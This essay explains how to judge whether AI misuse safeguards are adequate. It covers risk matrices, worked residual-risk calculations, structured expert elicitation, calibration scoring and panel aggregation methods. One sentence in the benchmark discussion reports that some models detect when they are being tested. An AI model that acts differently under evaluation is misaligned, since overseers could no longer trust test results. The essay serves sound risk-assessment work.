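# Expert judgment, risk matrices and bow-tie analysis in deciding whether AI safeguards are adequate

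## What it means to judge a mitigation adequate without data

Risk assessment means working out how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether to do more to prevent it. Analysts can start by counting when a harm is frequent, as road accidents are, but they have to rely on judgment when it is very rare or nobody has yet seen it. Engineers and regulators have developed several methods for structuring that judgment. In expert elicitation, analysts use a formal procedure to collect probabilities or other estimates from specialists, then combine them. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and the cell a danger falls in determines its priority. A bow-tie diagram puts one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and marks the barriers along each path.

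Expert judgment, risk matrices and bow-tie analysis come from outside AI. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They recommended versions of all three methods to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work), but warned that such techniques would not be sufficient for catastrophic risks. Companies may need these methods for each new model. When testers find that a model can help with something dangerous, engineers build safeguards, and someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, usually without a record of harms to consult.

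### From a capability to a harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A kitchen knife is the same hazard in a locked drawer as in a toddler's hand, but the risk is much lower in the drawer. With AI, the hazard is usually something a model can do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software.

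A mitigation, or safeguard, is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, uses "mitigation" only for actions that limit harm once a risk has materialised. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also applies the word to prevention, which is the more useful sense for AI. A barrier is a mitigation at a particular point on the path from hazard to harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place, and tolerance is the level of risk that the people responsible are prepared to accept. A mitigation is adequate if the residual risk is below the tolerance. An adequate safeguard can therefore still let some harm through, which is why ISO/IEC advise against the word "safe" where readers might take it as a promise of no risk.

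Ziosi and colleagues sketch a path of this kind. A criminal group with moderate resources wants to extort small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The group uses a model to collect staff email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. Some messages fool their recipients, some of the code runs, and some firms lose money or data. The model reduces the skill and time needed for each step, so the group attacks more often and succeeds more often.

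Barriers can sit anywhere along such a path. The AI company can train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, or close suspicious accounts. The target firm can keep backups, which don't prevent the attack but considerably reduce the loss. Filters and account closures resemble what ISO/IEC call guards, and their guide ranks guards below a design that removes the hazard, since "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated". AI developers are less able to remove hazards by design. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model is produced by optimisation over huge amounts of data, without a blueprint of its internal logic, which makes it hard to give firm guarantees about its behaviour.

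The path also shows why a capability is only one part of a risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) expresses risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts the sequence, the probability that it is completed, and the size of the resulting harm. A more capable model can raise any of these, but so can more criminals or weaker defences among their targets, even if the model stays the same.

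### Three judgments inside one verdict

Deciding whether safeguards are adequate requires judging how large the risk would be without the mitigation, how much of that risk the mitigation removes, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. People often treat these three questions as one.

Suppose that each year people make forty attempts at some kind of misuse that depend on a model's help, and that 5% of these, or two a year, would cause serious harm if nobody intervened. The company installs a filter that stops 90% of the attempts, and its account monitoring stops 80% of those that pass the filter. It decided in advance to tolerate no more than 0.1 serious harms a year, or one per decade.

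| Barriers in place | Calculation | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 × 0.05 | 2 |
| Filter | 2 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Filter and account monitoring | 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
| *Tolerance, for comparison* | *chosen, not calculated* | *0.1* |

With both barriers, the residual risk is 0.04 serious harms a year, or one every 25 years. This is within the tolerated level, so the safeguards pass. The filter alone would leave a risk twice that level.

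Some attackers would manage without AI. Their harms do not "depend on a model's help", so the forty should exclude them and count only uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. To separate the two, Murray and colleagues estimate the risk with little or no use of AI before they estimate what AI adds. The example also supposes that blocked attackers give up. If half of them moved to a rival's model with weaker safeguards, the company's own figure would stay at 0.04, but the world would be less safe than that figure suggests.

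The calculation also requires the success rate of monitoring against attempts that have already beaten the filter. A company is more likely to have tested its monitoring separately, against misuse in general. If it uses the 80% from that test, it assumes that the two barriers fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the true figure is higher than 0.04.

Any one of these figures could be quite wrong without changing the verdict. If the rest of the example holds, the residual risk reaches the tolerance only when the filter stops as little as 75% of attempts, monitoring stops as little as 50%, or the unmitigated risk is five harms a year instead of two. But smaller errors can change the verdict if they occur together. With the filter at 85% and monitoring at 60%, the residual risk is 0.12 harms a year, which is above the tolerance, so the safeguards are inadequate.

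### What is fact and what is choice

The unmitigated risk and the size of the reduction are matters of fact. Some number of harms would have happened without the filter, even if nobody can find out what it is. Usually nobody can observe it directly, because the same year cannot happen both with and without the filter. If one person estimates the unmitigated risk at two harms a year and another estimates twenty, they disagree about a fact, and better evidence could in principle settle the disagreement.

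No experiment could show that a particular limit on risk is the correct one. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites both standards and sets out the choices involved in setting any such limit, including how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of further mitigation should count, and how cautious to be when all of this is uncertain.

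It therefore matters who decides how much risk is acceptable. In traditional safety engineering, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. For AI, that person normally works for the company that wants to release the model. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit on acceptable risk, while Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers and democratic deliberation. In practice, most companies publish their limits as capability thresholds (levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards) and leave their tolerance for actual harm implicit.

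It is easier to separate fact from value on paper than in an organisation. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed in advance protects against motivated reasoning, because a company cannot see its estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. They concede that a fixed limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates. Suppose the analysts at the company in the example report 0.12. The company could raise its tolerance to 0.15, which outsiders would notice if the tolerance were public. It could also ask whether the filter's 85% was too pessimistic, since the factual figures are so uncertain. I think outsiders would probably miss this because it is such a small matter.

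The scope of a tolerance is also a value choice that can look like a technical detail. The tolerance of 0.1 covers one kind of misuse. A company that allowed 0.1 for each of ten kinds would have accepted one serious harm a year without stating that total. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This raised the total only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but the rules now stated it explicitly.

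### Why counting harms does not settle the matter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for policymakers, describes robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other risks, especially those that future capabilities may bring, the evidence consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Part of the difficulty is that serious harms are rare. If they arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of a year with none is 96% when the true rate is 0.04 a year, 90% when it is 0.1, and 67% when it is 0.4, four times the tolerance. The company should therefore expect a first year without a serious harm whether or not its safeguards are adequate. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the rate is below 0.1, it would need about thirty years without one. A clean record does provide some information. Murray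 and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk, but an upper bound can be far higher than anyone would tolerate.

Thirty years of observation would also have to cover the same system throughout, and AI models change within months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, lists rapid gains in capability among the features that separate AI from older safety-critical industries, since such gains can suddenly shift the probabilities. The safeguards are also new, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that many controls on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, lack sustained evidence from deployment.

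Attackers also adapt, so a filter that stopped 90% of last year's attempts may stop far fewer once somebody has published a way round it. By contrast, corrosion in a pipe proceeds in the same way whatever the inspector does, so last year's failure rate is a fair guide to next year's. AI can itself supply new methods of attack and shift the balance between attack and defence. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason why methods built for fairly static systems are poorly suited to judging AI safeguards.

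Developers do have many test scores. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, can show that a model can write working attack code, but it doesn't measure how many people would use that ability, which targets they would choose or how much damage would follow. Jackson and colleagues accept benchmarks as indicators that a capability exists, but not as measures of how likely its use is or how serious the consequences would be. Benchmarks are flawed even as indicators, because top models reach the maximum score and some models detect that they are being tested.

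Incident records only partly make up for the missing data. Reporting is selective, damage estimates for similar events vary widely, and the common databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues add that as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders cannot see, it will become harder to collect data on unaided attacks, which are the baseline for measuring uplift. They expect that researchers may eventually have to measure uplift through experiments with recruited participants.

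Where data are too limited to yield a likelihood, OPSS says that expert judgment must supply one, together with a rationale and an estimate of its uncertainty. But Jackson and colleagues report that experts also struggle to give informed answers without any data to calibrate on.

### Words, bands and numbers

*Measurements for Information Security* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, defines three forms that an answer to the adequacy question can take. A qualitative assessment uses categories without numbers, such as rating the residual risk in the example "low". A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins or scores whose meaning does not carry over to other contexts. The same risk might score 2 out of 5, where 2 stands for anything from 0.01 to 0.1 harms a year, and a score of 2 need not mean half the risk of a score of 4. A quantitative assessment uses numbers that keep their proportions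 in every context, so a risk of 0.04 harms a year is half a risk of 0.08.

Murray and colleagues prefer numerical estimates because they can be shown to be wrong. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cyber losses is consistent with almost any outcome. If forecasters predict a tenfold increase and the yearly loss figures stay flat, they know their estimate needs correcting. Numbers also let assessors compare a risk with a tolerance, which they must do to judge adequacy. A rating of "low" cannot be compared with a tolerance of 0.1 until someone has defined "low". Ziosi and colleagues make the opposing case that a score can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

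Both points seem right. In the example, 0.04 written alone looks as firm as a count of past accidents, even though every factor in it might be a guess. If the same analysts had reported "0.04, and probably between 0.005 and 0.5", the risk owner would have seen that the tolerance of 0.1 lies well inside the range.

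## Turning one expert's judgment into a probability

When nobody has counted the harms, experts have to estimate a range such as "between 0.005 and 0.5 a year". In the simplest case, an analyst interviews one expert about one uncertain quantity and records the answer as quantiles. Each quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth has a stated chance of falling below. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a common format that uses the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert considers the truth equally likely to lie above or below the middle value, and 90% likely to lie between the outer two.

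### Choosing the expert and the question

Age, experience and standing among peers rarely identify the best estimator in a group, according to Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. Knowledge of the quantity being estimated matters more, and *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* ranks it above training in probability. For a filter that blocks misuse of an AI model, a good candidate would be someone who has spent months breaking similar filters and did not build this one. Analysts can also test candidates on questions with known answers, and some methods weight experts by the results.

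The analyst then needs a question with a definite answer. "Is this safeguard effective?" is too vague, because two experts could agree on every fact about a filter and still answer differently if one is thinking of bored teenagers and the other of a criminal group with a budget. Scientists advising on the Montserrat volcano answered a much better question, which *Expert Elicitation Case Histories* (Aspinall, 2013) gives as typical: how likely was it, under current conditions, that lava would start to flow again within a year, before any other significant development? Their median answer was 34.1%, with an interval from 6.3% to 66.1%. The interval is wide, but anyone could check the outcome a year later.

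A comparable question about the filter might read:

> One hundred people who can program but have never attacked an AI model try to get working instructions for the prohibited task from the model with the filter on. Each spends 40 hours trying in the four weeks after release. Two outside specialists judge whether the instructions work. How many of the 100 people will fail?

This version has a population, a time span and a criterion of success. The company could run the trial, though it may never do so, and the result would show whether the expert was right. *Reference Case Methods* likewise favours quantities that an expert might observe directly. But because this version is so precise, an answer about novices with 40 hours does not cover an organised group with six months. The analyst has to ask about that group separately, or get a further judgment on how closely the trial resembles real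 misuse.

### The interview

The expert first reviews the evidence, such as test results for this filter, the record of similar filters and the known ways around them. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations, usually brings a junior colleague who has recently reviewed the literature and has no reputation at stake in the field. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan writes that the colleague speaks up when an answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work and changes the answer. More often the expert knows it and explains why they distrust it, for instance because they doubt that the other group calibrates its instrument properly.

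Morgan also gives the expert cards, each naming a factor that could affect the quantity. The expert sorts them by strength of influence, then by how much each adds to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ. For example, the language of a request might strongly affect whether a filter catches it, yet add little uncertainty if the company has tested every major language. The attackers' persistence could add more uncertainty if nobody knows how persistent they will be.

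The next step is to ask for the extremes, which Morgan illustrates with a colleague who has often driven to the airport at midday. Asked for the longest the drive could take in normal traffic, the colleague first says 45 minutes. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a drive that took 60 minutes and led to a missed flight. After another prompt, the colleague raises the maximum to 65 minutes. The colleague puts the minimum at 25 to 30 minutes. Morgan then asks for probabilities at points in between, and the colleague gives a 98% chance of arriving in under 60 minutes and a 65% chance of needing more than 40. Morgan asks for a best estimate only at the end.

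Hemming and colleagues use a shorter, four-question format. They ask the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. They cite earlier experiments in which this format produced less overconfidence than asking for fixed quantiles.

The last of the four questions, which asks how confident the expert is in the range, can change the verdict. Suppose the expert expects the filter to stop between 78% and 95% of attempts, gives 88% as a best estimate, and is 60% confident in the range. In the example of forty attempts a year, the safeguards were inadequate only if the filter stopped 75% or less, so an analyst who treated 78% as the worst case would pass them. But the expert has allowed a 40% chance that the true value lies outside the range. One simple way to get a 90% range is to multiply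 the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, which turns the 10 points below it into 15 and the 7 points above it into 10.5. The new range, 73% to 98.5%, includes values at which the safeguards are inadequate.

Stretching the range in proportion is only a convention, so the analyst should check the result by asking about the same belief in a different way, such as asking for the chance that the filter stops fewer than 75% of attempts. The stretched range implies an answer slightly above 5%. If the expert says 20%, the two answers conflict, and the expert has to decide which to keep. In the airport interview, a best estimate of 35 minutes would have needed a similar discussion, given the 65% chance of a drive longer than 40 minutes. The analyst records the expert's reasons along with the numbers. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for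 European food safety work, includes this step in every method of elicitation.

### How often experts miss

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for many quantities, about 90% of the true values should fall inside them. With ten ranges, the expert should expect one miss, though the actual number will vary by chance.

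| Misses in ten 90% ranges | Chance that a well-calibrated expert misses at least this often |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Colson and Cooke use the last three rows to show how evidence against an expert builds up. Three misses might be bad luck, but five almost certainly mean that the ranges are too narrow. This test doesn't work on a single estimate of a single filter, because whether one true value falls inside one range is very weak evidence.

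People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained the truth 98% of the time. In most of these studies, the truth fell outside the range about 30% of the time. Sophisticated participants had the same bias as naive ones. Morgan's summary of 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions, shows the same general tendency.

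Experts are often poorly calibrated even within their own field. Colson and Cooke examined 33 elicitation studies in which each expert answered between seven and seventeen test questions on the subject of the study. Of about 320 experts, only 87 gave answers that were statistically compatible with good calibration at the 5% level. The other 233 failed, whereas only about 16 would have failed by chance if all of them had been well calibrated. About a third of the whole group scored below 0.0001, far under the 0.05 threshold.

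Even careful measurements can have error bars that are too narrow. Morgan shows that for more than two decades, the intervals around the recommended values for the speed of light excluded the best value known today.

### Sources of error and the steps that counter them

Tversky and Kahneman traced many errors of judgment to mental shortcuts that usually work well. One of these is anchoring, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

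An expert judging a safeguard is likely to anchor on the company's own test result. If told that a filter stopped 95% of attempts in testing, the expert may subtract a few percentage points for real attackers when the evidence justifies subtracting twenty. Analysts ask for the low and high values first so that the expert doesn't settle on a central number and then build a narrow range around it. This only partly solves the problem, because the expert has already seen the 95% figure.

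Anchoring also distorts judgments about events with several parts. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from a bag. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which had a 48% chance, rather than on a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance. People seem to start from the probability of one draw and stay too close to it.

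If a filter has ten independent weaknesses, each with a 5% chance of discovery, there is a 40% chance that somebody finds at least one. An expert who starts from 5% will probably end up too low and overrate the filter. If an attack needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has only a 33% chance, and an expert who starts from 80% will overrate the danger. Analysts can avoid both mistakes by asking the expert for the probability of each part and doing the arithmetic themselves, much as Morgan would split the airport trip into the walk to the car, the drive and the walk to the gate. They then have to check whether the parts are independent.

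Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked whether each list had more men or more women. Listeners wrongly chose whichever sex had the more famous names. An expert who remembers one notorious way round a filter may therefore underrate filters in general, while an expert who cannot imagine a new kind of attack, or a team that leaves a route to failure off its diagram, may overrate them. The review of evidence is the main remedy, and Morgan's card set includes blanks so that the expert can add a missing factor, but neither helps much with an attack that nobody has thought of.

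Overconfidence depends partly on how the analyst asks the question. Tversky and Kahneman had one group estimate 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, by naming a value that they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of falling below, or of exceeding. These events happened 24% of the time, so the group was overconfident. A second group received the first group's median values and gave the odds that the true figure lay above or below each one. If both groups had held the same beliefs and expressed them without bias, the second group would have answered 9 to 1. Its median answer was 3 to 1, and events to which it gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time, so it was underconfident.

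Overconfidence about a filter could hide the possibility that matters most to the decision. A range of 85% to 93% implies there is almost no chance of the value being 75%, where the verdict changes. Asking how confident the expert is gives them a chance to admit that the range is narrow, and the consistency check uses both formats to take advantage of the difference between them.

Motivated judgment, in which people reach the answer that suits them, is a separate problem. Tversky and Kahneman stressed that wishful thinking did not cause the biases they described. The evidence on motivation here is weaker. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* summarises a 1999 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked foreign-policy experts about alternative courses of history. Liberals believed that relatively minor events could have made the Soviet Union a lot better. The study recorded existing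 opinions rather than giving people a motive and measuring its effect, so a sincere theory of history could explain the liberals' answer as well as wishful thinking could.

An engineer who designed the filter, or a manager whose launch date depends on it, has an incentive to prefer an estimate of 95% to one of 80%. The main defence is choosing an expert without a stake in the result. It also helps if the expert gives written reasons, since outsiders can then see whether the company questioned only the estimates it disliked.

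### What readers make of "very unlikely"

Many experts would rather state a probability in words than as a number, some for fear of false precision. But decision-makers who aren't told how strong the evidence is have to guess, as *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to get the benefits of both words and numbers by defining its words as probabilities. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult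 the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word.

A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as below 70%. Among those without numbers in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Some of the confusion may have come from a few sentences that the researchers had reworded into awkward double negatives. The table of definitions helped only slightly, but numbers in the text lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

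A much larger study found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers understood the words as the IPCC meant them, and still only 40% when the numbers appeared beside them. Budescu recommends keeping the words, always adding a numerical range, and moving the boundaries of the ranges closer to how people ordinarily use the words.

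Specialists disagree about such words too. Morgan reports an exercise in which senior members of a science board advising the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned probabilities to terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000. The range that some members called "likely" overlapped with the range that others called "not likely".

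"Low risk" is vaguer than any of the IPCC's phrases. It usually has no time span, and it may describe the risk before or after mitigation. It could also cover both 0.04 and 0.12 serious harms a year, although the first is below the tolerance in the earlier example and the second is above it. If readers also pull small probabilities towards 50%, a safety team that writes "very unlikely" to mean 4% may alarm a board that reads it as one in three. An assessor who expects 0.04 harms a year, and thinks the rate is probably between 0.005 and 0.5, could instead write "low (about a 4% chance of at least one serious harm this year, probably between 0.5% and 39%)".

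### When not to ask an expert

Morgan's 2014 PNAS paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, sets out the limits of expert elicitation. Morgan argues that elicitation makes sense when a decision cannot wait for research to finish, but that it is not a cheap substitute for research. It also requires somebody with predictive expertise in the subject, because people can know a great deal about a topic without being able to predict it. Morgan becomes more doubtful as questions move away from natural science and well-tested models towards the behaviour of individuals and societies.

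Colson and Cooke also consider elicitation unnecessary if someone can observe the quantity, or if there are plenty of past data and agreement on how to use them. They add that it may not be worth the effort if the answer would barely affect the decision. Their ideal subject is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in theory but not in practice.

By these standards, experts can estimate some of the numbers in a judgment about an AI safeguard much better than others. A company that can afford the trial with 100 novices should run it and use its experts for what the trial leaves out. Some people probably can make informed predictions about whether a known technique will get past a revised filter, since that is a technical matter. The estimate of forty attempts a year is much more doubtful because it depends on what criminals want, what rival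 models offer them and what they read in the news, which is the kind of human behaviour Morgan had in mind.

The usual reply is that someone will supply a number anyway. Writing about the regulation of hazardous industries, Otway and colleagues point out that expert judgment has always played a large part in risk analysis, often unrecognised, and that a formal process at least lets other people review it. EFSA expects nearly every assessment to need some judgments of probability. A company that declines to elicit the number of attempts still ends up estimating it. An analyst may type forty into a spreadsheet, or a manager may approve the release on the feeling that misuse will be rare. Either judgment is open to the same biases as a formal elicitation, but comes without a range or a reason that a critic could challenge.

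This is a good argument against leaving judgments hidden, but it doesn't show that a formal estimate is accurate. *Reference Case Methods* found that almost none of the methods analysts can choose from has much empirical support. A careful interview can't enable an expert to predict what nobody can predict, and it can make a guess look more respectable than it is.

When an expert's ability to predict is doubtful, an analyst can ask an easier question. With the filter at 90% and account monitoring at 80%, the company in the example would reach its tolerance only at 100 attempts a year. The expert then has to judge only whether attempts could plausibly exceed 100 a year, rather than predict how many there will be. If the expert cannot rule that out, the company has a reason to strengthen the safeguards or start counting attempts.

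## Combining and scoring a panel of experts

Two experts can go through equally careful interviews and still disagree. Suppose each is 90% confident in a range for the share of attempts that the filter in the example stops, but one gives 70% to 74% and the other gives 90% to 94%. The safeguards are inadequate if the filter stops 75% or less, so the company could get either verdict by choosing whom to ask. Analysts usually question a panel instead. Hemming and colleagues put the typical size at 5 to 12 people, beyond which extra members add little. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so the group's average is often more accurate than its median member.

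Somebody then has to combine the panel's answers into one. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, distinguish behavioural aggregation, in which experts talk until they agree, from mathematical aggregation, in which the analyst applies a formula. The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of expert. Averaging the ends of the two experts' ranges gives 80% to 84%, which both experts consider very unlikely, and the safeguards pass. Averaging their probabilities instead gives about a 50% chance that the filter stops less than 75%, because one expert is nearly certain that it does.

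Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call averaging the experts' ranges "a very common and rather severe mistake". Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that panels combined this way failed a calibration test in 18 of 33 studies.

### How much the experts should talk

In the Delphi method, experts communicate only through a facilitator, who sends them all the same questions, collects their answers, and returns a summary without names. The experts then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds. The method is based on the assumptions that experts can learn from one another in writing and that a meeting would give senior or forceful people too much influence. It began as a way to reach consensus, though many organisers no longer require it.

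Estimates often become more accurate over the rounds, according to Hanea and colleagues, but experts can also converge without getting closer to the truth. Improvement seems to depend on experts sharing their reasons as well as their numbers. Misunderstandings are harder to clear up at a distance. If one expert counts each message to the model as an attempt and another counts a week's work by one attacker as a single attempt, their figures for the filter will differ, and several rounds of summaries might not reveal why.

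The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, or SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework), for small groups of experts who meet with a trained facilitator. The experts review a file of evidence, and each privately writes down a range and a few quantiles. The facilitator shows everyone's distributions side by side and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator fits a curve to that judgment and states what it implies, such as a 12% chance that a filter stops less than 75% of attempts. The group adjusts the curve until it accepts the implications.

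SHELF is based on the assumption that experts can weigh one another's arguments better than a formula can, and that a good facilitator can keep dominant members in check. Hanea and colleagues are skeptical of consensus methods in general. They warn of groupthink and overconfidence, and point out that outsiders cannot easily verify or reproduce an agreement reached by talking. SHELF's imaginary observer is meant to let experts keep their own opinions, but it doesn't show an outsider why one argument counted for more than another.

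The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines group discussion with private estimates. Each expert first studies the question and answers alone, often in the four-question format that starts with the lowest plausible value. The experts then see everyone's answers and discuss them, in person or online, with a facilitator who encourages them to compare evidence and agree on what the words mean. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines these mathematically. This design is based on the assumption that discussion improves what experts know but can distort the numbers they state in front of others. Hemming and colleagues found that feedback and discussion improved the final judgments in an exercise where 58 experts predicted the results of future monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef.

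### Scoring experts in the Classical Model

Roger Cooke's Classical Model keeps discussion to a minimum. Experts may meet for a briefing and some practice, but then each answers alone. Many analysts fear that people who have talked will make the same errors, which then no longer cancel out. Cooke deals with disagreement by testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do well. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes the aim as "rational consensus", meaning that the experts and the sponsor commit to a method of combining answers before they see its result, but don't have to adopt that result as a personal belief.

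The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not. For the filter, a seed question might be what share of attempts an earlier version stopped in an unpublished trial. The experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for both the seed questions and the target questions, which the study is meant to answer. They should know enough to give a useful range for each seed question. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

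The three quantiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall in the lowest bin 5% of the time, in each middle bin 45% of the time and in the highest bin 5% of the time. Suppose experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. A's true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 times in the four bins, and B's fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. The analyst measures the gap between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p* with a quantity called relative information, summed over the four bins:

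*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

It is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones, and it grows as they diverge.

| Bin | *p* | *s* for A | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) for A | *s* for B | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0693 | 0.3 | 0.5375 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.0471 | 0.2 | −0.1622 |
| 50% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.0471 | 0.2 | −0.1622 |
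| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.0693 | 0.3 | 0.5375 |
| Total, *I*(*s*, *p*) | | | 0.0444 | | 0.7507 |

The analyst multiplies each total by twice the number of questions, here 20, which gives 0.89 for A and 15.0 for B. For a well-calibrated expert answering independent questions, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to one. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a result at least this large. It is 0.83 for A and 0.0018 for B, so a well-calibrated expert would do as badly as B only about twice in a thousand tests. A's score is the highest possible with ten questions, because matching the expected shares exactly would require four and a half answers in a bin.

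For a third expert, C, the true values fall 1, 6, 2 and 1 times in the bins, which gives a score of 0.39, less than half of A's. Hanea and Nane show that an expert could drop from A's result to C's just by getting some medians exactly right, because the method counts an exact hit as falling below the median. The calibration score does not reward estimates for being close to the truth. Colson and Cooke defend this by arguing that seed questions come in different units, and that it makes no sense to add an error measured in bacteria to one measured in micrograms per litre.

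Calibration alone is not enough, because an expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore measures how concentrated each distribution is, usually by comparing it with a flat one. For each question, the analyst takes the range that covers every expert's quantiles and, for a seed question, the true value, then extends it by 10% at both ends. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has bins that cover 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of that range, so the information score is

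2 × [0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2)] = 0.55.

An expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 scores 1.15 despite the wider range, because 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17. Each expert's information score is the average of these scores over the seed questions.

### From scores to weights

The analyst weights each expert in proportion to the product of their calibration and information scores, but gives zero weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05 and the three experts have the information scores below.

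| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.664 | 59% |
| B | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0% (below the cut-off) |
| C | 0.39 | 1.2 | 0.468 | 41% |

B's ranges are the most informative, but B would have received only 0.3% of the weight even without a cut-off. Calibration largely determines the product of the two scores, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor.

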